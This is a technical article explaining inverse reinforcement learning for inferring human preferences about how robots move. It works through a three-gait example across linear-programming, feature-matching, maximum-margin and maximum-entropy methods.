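# Inverse reinforcement learning and human preferences about how robots move

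## Inferring a reward function from watched movement

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores each state and action, and an agent seeks the highest total score over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the scores and a computer finds the behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a camera might record someone walking across a room, and an algorithm would then look for a scoring rule under which those steps were a good choice. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications to helicopter flight, boat sailing, driving styles and robots that must avoid colliding with pedestrians while passing them. For a robot's gait, the hope is that a rule recovered from human movement will make the robot move the way a person would like it to, though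 it is not obvious that it will.

### The forward problem and its inverse

Most of this work rests on the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. It has five parts. A state holds everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a walking robot, that means joint angles and velocities, the position of the trunk and the robot's place in the room. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as applying certain torques at the joints. The dynamics give the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, from the current state and action. They depend on both the body and the ground, so a heavier leg or a wet floor changes them. The last two parts are the reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about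 0.35.

The states can be coarser than this. Lee and Popović, in *Learning Behavior Styles with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with animated characters whose movement consists of short recorded clips. Each state is the current clip plus the character's position and orientation, and each action is the choice of the next clip.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The value of a state under a policy π is the discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from there on:

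V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s and following π.

A policy is optimal if no other policy achieves a higher value from any state. When the next state is certain, the best attainable value V(s) is the maximum of R(s, a) + γV(s′) over all actions a, where s′ is the state that a leads to. Because of the second term, an optimal walker may slow down before a corner. The slow step has a low reward but leads to a state from which better steps follow.

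The forward problem is to find an optimal policy given the dynamics and the reward function. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the inverse problem in 1998. In the wording that Lee and Popović credit to him, the task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour and environment. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the difference in terms of the data, which contain states, actions and next states but no rewards.

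Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then derived three algorithms that use linear programming to pick one member of the set. Two need the demonstrator's entire policy, including the action in situations that never came up. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is the realistic case for movement, since nobody can write down what a person would do with her legs in every possible posture.

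Many reward functions can usually explain the same behavior, a difficulty that, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, Russell had noticed by 1998. In the classical formulation, as Arora and Doshi describe it, the learner also sees every state and action perfectly, knows the dynamics in full and assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. A recording of someone's walk meets none of these conditions exactly. For example, a camera records where the limbs went but not the muscle forces that moved them.

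### Why not copy the actions?

An engineer who wants a robot to walk well could write the controller by hand. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that it is often easier to write a reward function for the overall objective and leave the detailed steps to reinforcement learning. That works when the objective is simple. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng give driving as a harder case, because a driver balances several aims at once and few people could state exactly how they trade one against another. By Arora and Doshi's count, the learned reward in the helicopter work that drew attention to the field had 24 features. Setting 24 weights by trial and error is slow, and it is easier for an expert pilot to demonstrate the flying.

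The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it. Behaviour cloning treats the recording as pairs of states and actions and fits a policy to them by supervised learning, without a reward function. Training usually makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. The method is widely used, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that every variant still has an old weakness. Training covers only the states that the demonstrator visited, and the robot's own small errors carry it into others. For example, a slightly misplaced foot tilts the trunk a little further than it ever tilted in the recording. The policy has no data for that posture, so the next step is likely to be worse.

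Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) put a bound on the harm from this drift in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the copy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps with a penalty of at most 1 per step. A single error can take the copy off the expert's path for the rest of the task, adding a penalty of up to T. Such an error can happen at any of the T steps, so the expected extra penalty can reach T²ε. A controller that issues 50 commands a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. At an error rate of one in ten thousand, the bound allows an extra penalty of 100, whereas errors that did no lasting harm would add 0.1 on average. T²ε is an upper limit, though for some problems the extra penalty does grow with the square of T.

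Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the learner run its own policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes with little loss of performance. The expert's part is hard for a task like walking, because a person who can show a robot how she walks can hardly name the correct ankle torque for a posture she has never been in.

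Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the squared growth is largely due to how the older analysis measured error. If the expert is deterministic, the copy minimises logarithmic loss and uses the same parameters at every time step, and the class of policies considered includes the expert's, the copy's shortfall in reward grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. If the total reward also stays within a fixed range, the shortfall need not grow at all. They trained copies of an expert on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, for episodes of different lengths, and the shortfall did not increase with length.

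Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some worst-case problems, the error of any smooth, deterministic copy of the expert grows exponentially with the length of the task. These problems have continuous actions, such as torques, and dynamics unknown to the learner. The error grows this way even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out if left alone. The proof uses two possible systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. A policy that copies the expert closely enough to count as a good imitation destabilises at least one of them.

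The walker experiment does not contradict this, since a result on one benign task is weak evidence about the worst one. The 2025 paper also reports that copying still works if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out over states, and that in simulation the errors shrank when the policy committed to several actions at a time. The first finding suggests that a recording with a few stumbles and recoveries is probably more useful than a flawless one.

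The exponential result also covers inverse reinforcement learning when the learner has no further contact with its environment, which is the most important detail for the case in favour of rewards. Inferring a reward therefore does not by itself correct drift. If drift is corrected, the correction comes from optimising the reward afterwards, in a simulator or by practice, where the robot can learn from the consequences of its own errors.

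Drift therefore seems a weaker reason to want the reward than introductory accounts tend to suggest, and a better reason is that the robot or its surroundings may change. Arora and Doshi attribute to Russell the argument that a reward function transfers more readily than a policy. A small change in the dynamics can make a policy useless, because the policy is a list of responses suited to the old dynamics and doesn't include their purpose. Joint torques that carry a tall robot smoothly over a flat floor will trip a short one on a ramp. A reward for forward speed and low jerk still applies to the short robot, which can look for new torques that score well. The argument holds only if the learned reward captured what mattered to the walker, and not something that merely went along with it on the original floor.

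### Motion style

A reward function for the task of walking to a door could give 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, with discounting to make earlier arrivals worth more. People who walk calmly, walk backwards or lurch would all receive the same total if they arrived at the same moment. This reward function doesn't distinguish between motion styles, which are the different ways someone could carry out the same task.

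Lee and Popović encountered this problem in animation. Their characters could reach a target by taking many backward steps, changing momentum jarringly or constantly switching between walking and running, all without violating the task reward. A designer who wants natural movement has to add terms to the reward, and the result is sensitive to how they are weighted. In an example with only two features, fewer than two per cent of the possible weightings produced acceptable behaviour, and Lee and Popović expected the share to fall drastically with more features. They were interested in how a character gets about, such as how it goes around an obstacle. Other animators use "style" to mean how the body itself moves, as in a sad walk or a limp. The definition above covers both.

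Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an agent that acts for the same person in one task after another. They modelled the person's reward as a known task reward plus an intrinsic part that stays the same across tasks. For a moving robot, the task reward would come from the job, such as opening a door or working in a kitchen, and a dislike of jerky motion would belong to the constant part. The robot could then learn a style of movement on one errand and use it on the next. Whether people's tastes in movement are that constant needs to be tested, since someone may like a brisk robot in a warehouse and a slow one beside a cot.

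Demonstrations collected from several people contain several styles of movement, and a robot that learns by copying them can average those styles together. If some people step to the left of a chair and others step to the right, the average path runs into the chair. *Physical AI* treats this averaging of distinct strategies as an error separate from drift.

In a small example of the reward for style, a person can walk to the door in one of three gaits, each with a score for speed and a score for smoothness.

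| Gait | Speed | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 |

All three gaits complete the task. The reward of a gait is a weighted sum of its features, w₁ × speed + w₂ × smoothness. Because the person chooses only once, dynamics and discounting don't matter, and the decision process has one state and three actions. The forward problem is then trivial. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, so A has the highest reward. In the inverse problem, the weights are unknown and the observer sees the person choose B. B ranks second on both features, so if she is optimising these features at all, she is trading one against the other.

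### From behaviour to reward, and from reward to wishes

Suppose an algorithm now returns a pair of weights under which B is the best gait, and an engineer installs them in a robot. The engineer has made two inferences. The first is that these weights explain how the walker moves, which depends on assumptions about which features the walker cares about, what her body can do, and how reliably she picks the best option. The second is that the walker wants the robot to use the same weights. She may not, for example if she walks in gait B because of a sore knee.

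Some applications need only a reward function that explains how people move, whether or not they like moving that way. Arora and Doshi separate work that learns from an expert in order to build an agent with the expert's preferences from work that learns from another agent in order to predict it, such as forecasts of taxi routes or of where pedestrians will go. The two uses that Ng and Russell proposed divide along a similar line. One is to find out what reward a natural system optimises. The other is apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert, and it assumes that the expert's reward is the right one for the apprentice. That assumption is reasonable for a helicopter pilot hired to show good flying, but much less so for a passer-by whom a camera happened to record. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans note that others, Russell above all, have proposed inverse reinforcement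 learning as a way for machines to learn human values. That use depends far more than a taxi forecast does on whether the inferred reward matches what people want.

The usual tests check only how well the learned reward explains the demonstrated movement. One measure that Arora and Doshi recommend, the inverse learning error, compares the value of the demonstrator's policy under the true reward with the value of the policy that the learned reward produces. A researcher can compute this in a simulation where she wrote the true reward, but not for a real person walking, whose true reward is unknown. For real people, researchers can instead check how often the learned policy matches the demonstrated actions. In the three-gait example, a robot that always chose B would pass that check perfectly, even if the person would rather it moved like C.

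## Matching the features of the demonstrated movement

The earliest algorithms for the inverse problem compare the demonstrated behaviour with alternatives. Ng and Russell compared the demonstrator's action in each state with the other available actions. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng compared whole policies by how much of each feature the policies accumulate. Newer methods have largely replaced both algorithms but use much of the same mathematics. The three-gait example is small enough to work through by hand.

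### Optimality as a set of inequalities

In the simplest case that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* covers, the observer knows the demonstrator's action in every state and the reward depends only on the state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition for that policy to be optimal in a few lines. Let the vector r list the rewards of all the states, and let v list their values under the demonstrated policy. Let P* be the table of probabilities with which the demonstrated actions lead from each state to each other state. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so, with I for the identity matrix,

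v = r + γP*v, which gives v = (I − γP*)⁻¹ r.

Another action a has its own table of probabilities, Pₐ. The demonstrated action is at least as good as a if it leads, on average, to states of at least equal value, meaning P*v ≥ Pₐv in every state. Substituting for v gives

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The dynamics and the policy fix everything on the left except r. With m states and k actions, this gives m(k − 1) linear inequalities in r. A reward function makes the policy optimal exactly when it satisfies them all. Any reward that is the same in every state, including zero everywhere, satisfies them.

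In the three-gait example, the condition is only that B scores at least as well as A and C. B scores at least as well as A when

0.8w₁ + 0.7w₂ ≥ 1.0w₁ + 0.2w₂, or w₂ ≥ 0.4w₁.

It scores at least as well as C when

0.8w₁ + 0.7w₂ ≥ 0.3w₁ + 0.9w₂, or w₂ ≤ 2.5w₁.

With positive weights, B is therefore best whenever the smoothness weight is between 0.4 and 2.5 times the speed weight. No negative weight satisfies both conditions. On a graph of w₂ against w₁, these weights fill a wedge with its point at the origin. Someone who cares twice as much about speed as about smoothness chooses B, and so does someone with the opposite priorities.

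The width of the wedge doesn't matter while the robot has only these three gaits, but suppose it also has a gait E, with speed 0.6 and smoothness 0.85. E scores higher than B if the smoothness weight is more than 1.33 times the speed weight, and lower if it is less. The wedge contains weights of both kinds, so we can't tell from her choice of B which of the two gaits she would want from the robot. Watching her choose between B and E would narrow the wedge, though she may be unable to walk like E.

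### Choosing one reward from the set

Ng and Russell's linear programme picks one reward from the set using two preferences. It favours rewards that separate the demonstrated action from the next-best action by a wide margin, added up over all states, and it penalises large rewards. In the form that Zhu and colleagues give, the programme maximises

Σ (value of the demonstrated action − value of the next-best action) − λ Σ |r(s)|,

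subject to the inequalities above and to a limit r_max on the size of any single reward. Both sums run over the states. The penalty, with its coefficient λ, tends to leave only a few states with a reward other than zero. The limit is there because doubling a reward function doubles every margin, so without it the programme could increase the margins for ever.

Applying the same rule to the gait weights, with a limit of 1 on each, gives w₁ = w₂ = 1 for any λ below 0.15. B then scores 1.5, and A and C score 1.2 each. Above 0.15 the penalty outweighs the margin and the programme returns zero for both weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general, and suggest searching for a λ just below it to get the simplest reward that still explains some of the behaviour. They let the user set r_max to any positive number.

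The walker's choice of B ruled out only the weights outside the wedge. The programme returned equal weights, in the middle of the wedge, because a wide margin scores well, but she may have nearly chosen A. The preference for few rewarded states is also an assumption about what people care about. Ng and Russell call their criteria heuristics, and other researchers use different ones. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, sets the margin at one unit and lets the demonstrated action fall short of it with a penalty.

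A margin can still be useful in practice. When the dynamics are estimated from data, a reward that makes the demonstrated action only slightly better than the others may make a different action best under the true dynamics. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaces the linear programme with a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two sets of points by a margin. In its experiments, the resulting rewards did better than the linear programme's at making the demonstrated policy optimal under the true dynamics. This is an engineering reason to prefer a margin, but it isn't evidence about which weights the walker has.

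The conventions can work well in a simulation where the true reward is known. Zhu and colleagues gave the programme an optimal policy for a grid of 256 cells. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 would mean the same pattern of rewards and a random guess would score about 0. The optimal policy for the recovered reward agreed with the demonstrated one in 94 per cent of cells. The inequalities guarantee that the demonstrated action is at least tied for best, so the other 6 per cent are presumably ties or rounding. However, the programme had the right action for every cell, and no recording of a person provides that.

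People also change goals during real recordings. Someone who walks to the door and then turns back to the window may cross the same spot in opposite directions. If the state doesn't include the person's current goal, there may be no informative reward that makes both directions optimal. Zhu and colleagues warn that the programme is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They suggest cutting the recording where the goal changes and fitting a separate reward to each part.

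### Proposing weights and comparing policies

According to The Gradient's explainer *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories proposes a reward, finds an optimal policy for it, compares that policy with the demonstrations, and then proposes a new reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) turned this loop into a method with a guarantee by changing the goal from recovering the demonstrator's reward to performing as well as the demonstrator under that reward.

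They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s, each between 0 and 1. The feature expectation of a policy π is the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

With γ = 0.9, a walker who keeps a speed of 0.8 at every step has a feature expectation for speed of 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectation have the same value whatever the weights are. The observer estimates the demonstrator's feature expectation, μ_E, by averaging over recordings of the demonstrator. If the features depend only on the state, the recordings need not include the demonstrator's actions, so film of a walk may be enough.

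The guarantee takes one line to prove. If a policy's feature expectation lies within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, and the weight vector has length at most 1, then

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, under which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The bound holds for all such weights, including the demonstrator's own, even if the learner never finds them. The demonstrator also does not need to walk optimally, because the policy matches whatever she does.

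The algorithm finds such a policy in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectation.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise solve the forward problem for these weights, add the resulting policy to the collection and go back to step 2.

For the walker who chose B, μ_E is (0.8, 0.7). Starting from gait A, the loop runs as follows.

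| Round | Speed weight | Smoothness weight | Margin t | Best gait under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.37 | 0.93 | 0.54 | C |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.21 | B |
| 3 | – | – | 0 | stop |

The weights in round 1 penalize speed because the demonstrator is slower than A, the only policy the loop can compare her with at that point. If the loop had started from B, it would have stopped at once without proposing any informative weights. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, interprets each proposed reward as a classifier that separates the demonstrator from the policies found so far. That seems the right way to read the table. Abbeel and Ng do not claim that the weights are the demonstrator's own.

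The upper limit on the number of rounds the algorithm needs depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. With k features, 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) recordings are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. For two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 7,000 recordings of a walk.

The method needed far fewer demonstrations in Abbeel and Ng's experiments. On a grid divided into 64 regions, each with its own weight, the learner performed nearly as well as the expert after a few demonstrations, while the copying methods they tested needed many more or never reached that level. One of those methods acted at random in any state the expert had not visited, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of learning a reward.

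Their driving experiment is more relevant to style. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers looked through the learned policies and picked one for each style. The nice driver spent 59.8 per cent of the time in the right-hand lane, and the learned policy spent 60.4 per cent. The nasty policy matched its driver less closely, spending 32 per cent of the time in the middle lane compared with the driver's 47 per cent. The weights mostly made sense. For example, the weight on collisions was negative for the nice style and positive for the nasty one.

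Abbeel and Ng judged the results by eye because there was no true reward to score them against. The experiment shows that a handful of features can be enough to reproduce a recognisable driving style. It gives no evidence about what the driver wanted from a car, since he was acting out each style for the test.

### Maximum-margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, dropped the assumption that the demonstrator is optimising anything. They looked for weights that make a planner reproduce the demonstrated route, combining examples from several maps with different starts and goals. The demonstrated route must outscore every other route by a margin that grows with a loss, such as the number of places the other route visits that the demonstrated one doesn't. The method allows violations but penalises them, so the problem can still be solved when a demonstration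 is imperfect.

In each round, a fast planner finds the best route under the current weights, with the loss added as a bonus so that bad routes score better than they should. The algorithm then shifts the weights towards the features of the demonstrated route and away from those of the planner's route. In one test on satellite images, a single example along a road produced a planner that followed roads in a different area, and a single example that kept to the trees produced one that stayed among trees. On another set of terrain data, a classifier trained to copy the next step predicted it correctly about 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its complete routes matched the examples poorly.

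The loss is also a convention, and it affects the weights. If an engineer considers A and C equally bad substitutes for B, the smallest weights that meet the required margins are equal for speed and smoothness. If she considers C twice as bad as A, the smoothness weight falls to 0.75 times the speed weight, even though the walker's movement is the same.

### Where feature matching breaks down

Suppose a second walker uses a moderate gait, with speed 0.65 and smoothness 0.55 at every stride. The robot still has only gaits A, B and C. Starting from A, the loop computes weights of −0.71 on speed and 0.71 on smoothness, and C scores best under these weights. A half-and-half mixture of A and C has an average speed of (1.0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65 and an average smoothness of (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55. These averages match the walker's exactly, so the margin is zero and the loop stops.

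If nobody picks a policy by hand, Abbeel and Ng's method returns such a mixture. The robot chooses one of the two gaits at random, with equal probability, at the start of each walk and keeps it to the end. The guarantee holds with ε = 0, yet half the walks are fast and jerky, the other half are slow and smooth, and no stride resembles the demonstrator's. The loop never tried B, whose features are 0.21 from hers, compared with 0.49 for both A and C.

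Lee and Popović ran into this problem with their animated characters, because choosing at random between standing still and running does not produce walking. Users of the algorithm usually take the policy in the mixture that is most like the demonstrator, but as the example shows, the loop can stop before it finds the closest one. Lee and Popović therefore built a convex variant that keeps searching for the closest single policy.

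*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) showed how to convert any mixture of policies into a single policy that has the same value and depends only on the current state. In each state, the new policy takes an action with probability equal to the share of the mixture's discounted visits to that state in which the mixture takes that action. The result is easier to describe, but the conversion does little to improve the style of movement. If the robot chose a gait at every stride, the converted policy would make each choice at random, and the robot would alternate between lurching and creeping within a single walk.

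The guarantee allows this because it covers only averages of the listed features, so the problem with mixtures comes partly from missing features. A preference for moderate speed at every stride can't be written as a weighted sum of speed and smoothness. It requires another feature, such as the squared difference between the speed and 0.65. That feature is 0 for the second walker and 0.1225 for both A and C, so the mixture would no longer match her.

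A missing feature can cause problems even without mixing. If the only features are speed and smoothness, the algorithm can't distinguish a gait that leans forward from an upright one with the same speed and smoothness. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss of value is at most proportional to the largest amount of reward that the features fail to capture in any state. This bound is reassuring when that amount is small, but adding up discounted rewards over time can multiply it by as much as 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 when γ is 0.99. In work on style, the missing feature may also be most of what the person cares about.

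Lee and Popović found missing features by watching how the learned motion differed from the example, then added terms for them, such as the orientation of the torso. They report that this took only a few attempts. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) automated this step by training simple classifiers or regressions to supply new features, and used the method for outdoor vehicles and legged robots.

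Syed and colleagues also consider the case where the engineer knows the sign of every weight. The learner can then look for a policy that beats the demonstrator on every feature. For example, gait B is faster and smoother than the second walker's own gait. The robot should walk like B if she cares only about speed and smoothness and more of each is better, but doing so would go against her preference if she likes a moderate gait for its own sake. The features of her gait are the same in both cases, so they don't show which is true.

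The remaining difficulty is computing time, because every round of the loop solves a complete forward problem. Lee and Popović's characters, which only choose among recorded clips, needed up to 200 rounds and half a day on a 2010 computer. A walking robot would need a full run of reinforcement learning in each round. Syed and colleagues replaced the loop with a single linear programme, which ran up to a hundred times faster than an earlier algorithm by Syed and Schapire. However, the linear programme needs a variable for every pair of state and action. Ten joint angles with ten settings each give ten billion states, before counting velocities.

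### What replaced these methods

Kang's account of current methods focuses on models in which the demonstrator chooses better actions more often but not always, adversarial training, and methods that match how often a policy visits each state and action. Economists were fitting models of imperfect choice in the 1980s. In 2008, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used a probability distribution over decisions while keeping the performance guarantee of the feature-matching methods.

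Newer methods still use feature matching. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) sets the reward weights directly from the difference between the demonstrator's expected features and the learner's, and improves the policy under that reward. A simplified version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm computes its weights from a similar difference. The 2024 method needs only the demonstrator's states.

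Ng and Russell's linear programme is still useful for small problems. Zhu and colleagues recommend it to psychologists and neuroscientists who estimate what a person or an animal finds rewarding, because most newer methods search for a local optimum and may give a different answer on each run. With the linear programme, two laboratories with the same data can reproduce each other's results if they also use the same λ and r_max. The programme solved Zhu and colleagues' 256-cell grid in 1.65 seconds, using a few lines of code and a standard solver.

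## Probability models of the demonstrator

Ng and Russell's inequalities work for a walker who always chooses gait B. If she instead uses B on 60 per cent of her walks and A and C on 20 per cent each, all three gaits have to be optimal. That is possible only if both features have zero weight, which makes every gait equally good and leaves unexplained why she uses B most often. A probability model avoids this problem by allowing her to sometimes pick a worse gait.

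In the usual model, each gait's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(gait) = exp(w · f) / Z.

Here f lists the gait's speed and smoothness, and Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all the gaits, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A person who chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational. They are more likely to choose a gait with a higher reward, but they could choose any of them. With both weights at 1, gaits A, B and C have rewards of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.2, and probabilities of about 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30.

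The likelihood of a pair of weights is the probability of the recorded walks under the model with those weights, and the observer looks for the weights with the highest likelihood. This walker uses A and C equally often, so their rewards must be equal, which requires w₁ = w₂ = w. She uses B three times as often as A, so B's reward must be higher by ln 3. That difference equals 0.3w, so both weights are ln 3 / 0.3, or about 3.66. A record of only ten walks would be just 2.2 times as probable with these weights as with weights of 1, so it would be weak evidence about the size of the weights.

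### Why the exponential?

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives its formula from feature matching. Many probability distributions over paths can have the same average features as the demonstrations. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Any other matching distribution would favour some paths over others in ways the features don't support.

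Let f(ζ) be the feature totals along a path ζ, and let f̃ be their average over the demonstrations. The task is to maximise the entropy subject to Σ p(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ p(ζ) = 1. With Lagrange multipliers w for the features and η for the total probability, setting the derivative with respect to p(ζ) to zero gives

−log p(ζ) − 1 + w · f(ζ) + η = 0, and therefore p(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z.

The reward weights are the multipliers. This derivation does not assume that the walker has a reward function, so treating the weights as her preferences requires a further assumption.

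The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is w · f̃ − log Z. Its gradient with respect to w is

f̃ − Σ p(ζ) f(ζ),

which is the demonstrated features minus the features that the model expects. In the example, the walker averages 0.74 for speed and 0.64 for smoothness. With weights of 1, the model expects 0.71 and 0.61, so both weights should rise by the same amount. They stop rising at 3.66, where the averages agree. When the dynamics are deterministic, the log-likelihood is concave, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak.

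With three gaits and two features, only one mixture of A, B and C has the right averages, so maximising entropy doesn't affect the result. If the observer believes that the walker could also have used gait E, with speed 0.6 and smoothness 0.85, more than one mixture fits. The walker would have the same averages if she used B on 60 per cent of her walks and never used E, or if she used E on 60 per cent and B on 10 per cent. The maximum entropy distribution is about 24 per cent A, 38 per cent B, 11 per cent C and 27 per cent E, and the weights become 3.33 for speed and 2.19 for smoothness. The model therefore predicts E on more than a quarter of her walks even if she has never used it. If her body can't produce E, including it distorts the weights.

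The method also doesn't solve the problem of the second walker, whose moderate gait has the same averages as an equal mixture of A and C. To reach that mixture, both weights must fall towards minus infinity, as if she disliked speed and smoothness. Maximum entropy replaces Abbeel and Ng's collection of policies with a single randomized policy, but it can't make up for a missing feature.

A long walk has too many possible paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the end. For each state, it adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that start there. These sums give the probability of each action. The algorithm then works forwards from the starting state to find how often the model visits each state, and multiplies those visits by the state's features.

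*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested this on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 states, and 22 features described the types of road and turn. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the most likely route under the model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route. Maximum margin planning reached 75.3 per cent, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4 per cent. The paper proposes using such weights both to predict and to recommend routes, but it tests only prediction. A taxi driver may avoid a road because of where passengers tend to wait, and that is a poor reason to recommend the detour to someone else.

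### Random outcomes and the soft Bellman equation

The 2008 derivation is exact when each action has only one possible result. When results are random, it relies on an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. The probability of an action then depends on the average of the exponential of the reward, which gives too much weight to lucky outcomes.

Suppose a walker can take a dry path with a reward of 1, or an icy shortcut with a reward of 3 if she keeps her footing and −3 if she slips, both equally likely. The average of exp(3) and exp(−3) is about 10.1, while exp(1) for the dry path is about 2.7. The approximation therefore predicts that she will take the shortcut 79 per cent of the time, although its average reward is zero. An observer using the approximation would have to distort the weights to explain a walker who usually takes the dry path.

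Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this. When the walker chooses, she doesn't yet know whether she will slip, so they maximise the entropy of each action given only the states and actions up to that moment. The solution has a recursive form. With discounting, as Kang writes it, the equations are

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

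V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over the actions a,

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The first two lines together are the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum of Q(s, a) in the ordinary equation for an optimal policy with the logarithm of a sum. The model now averages over chance outcomes before taking the exponential, so the icy shortcut counts as exp(0) = 1, and the model predicts it 27 per cent of the time.

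The soft value is at least the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. For the three gaits with weights of 1, the soft value is 2.41, the sum of an average reward of 1.32 and an entropy of 1.09. Kang also proves that each pass of the recursion multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 passes reduce the error at least a hundredfold.

Soft values also correct an error in models that apply the exponential rule to ordinary optimal values, one action at a time. Suppose three routes across a room are equally good, and two of them share their first few steps. At the first choice, the one-action model gives each branch 50 per cent, so the routes get 50, 25 and 25 per cent. These figures may differ for the return trip. In the soft recursion, the value of the branch with two routes is higher by ln 2, so each route gets a third. The one-action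 model matched 77.3 per cent of the distance on the taxi data, so the practical difference was small.

### What the size of the weights measures

If the walker shows only gait B, the fitted weights grow without limit because larger weights always fit better. B has a probability of 91 per cent with both weights at 10, and 99.5 per cent with both at 20. This probability approaches 100 per cent as the weights grow in any direction strictly inside the wedge of weights that make B best, so maximizing the likelihood doesn't narrow the wedge.

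The size of the weights therefore measures how consistently she chooses under the model. Many papers write this consistency as a separate factor β, called the inverse temperature, so that P ∝ exp(β w · f). Weights of 3.66 with β = 1 give the same predictions as weights of 1 with β = 3.66, so a researcher can estimate only the product of β and the weights from the recording. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a method for several demonstrators who share one reward but differ in skill. The researcher fixes an inverse temperature for each demonstrator before fitting the reward, so the size of the fitted weights depends on how skilled the researcher assumed each person to be.

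A robot's reward may combine a task reward with a style reward learned from a person's walk. If an engineer uses the fitted style weights without rescaling them, a very regular walker's style will count for more relative to the task than an irregular walker's, even if both walkers care equally about style.

The list of options also affects the size of the fitted weights. If the observer enters B twice, as two barely different gaits with 30 per cent each, the weights fall from 3.66 to 1.35, even though nothing about the walker has changed. For real movement, the number of ways to perform "the same" gait depends on how finely someone divides up the recording.

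There are three possible explanations for why the walker used A and C at all. Economists explain such choices with a private shock, an extra benefit or cost that the observer can't see and that varies from one occasion to the next. A second explanation is that the person gets a bonus for the entropy of her own choices, as if she liked variety. Kang proves that these two models lead to the same policy when the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution with mean zero and matching scale, so no one can distinguish them using recorded states and actions, however many there are. The third explanation is that the walker chose A and C by mistake.

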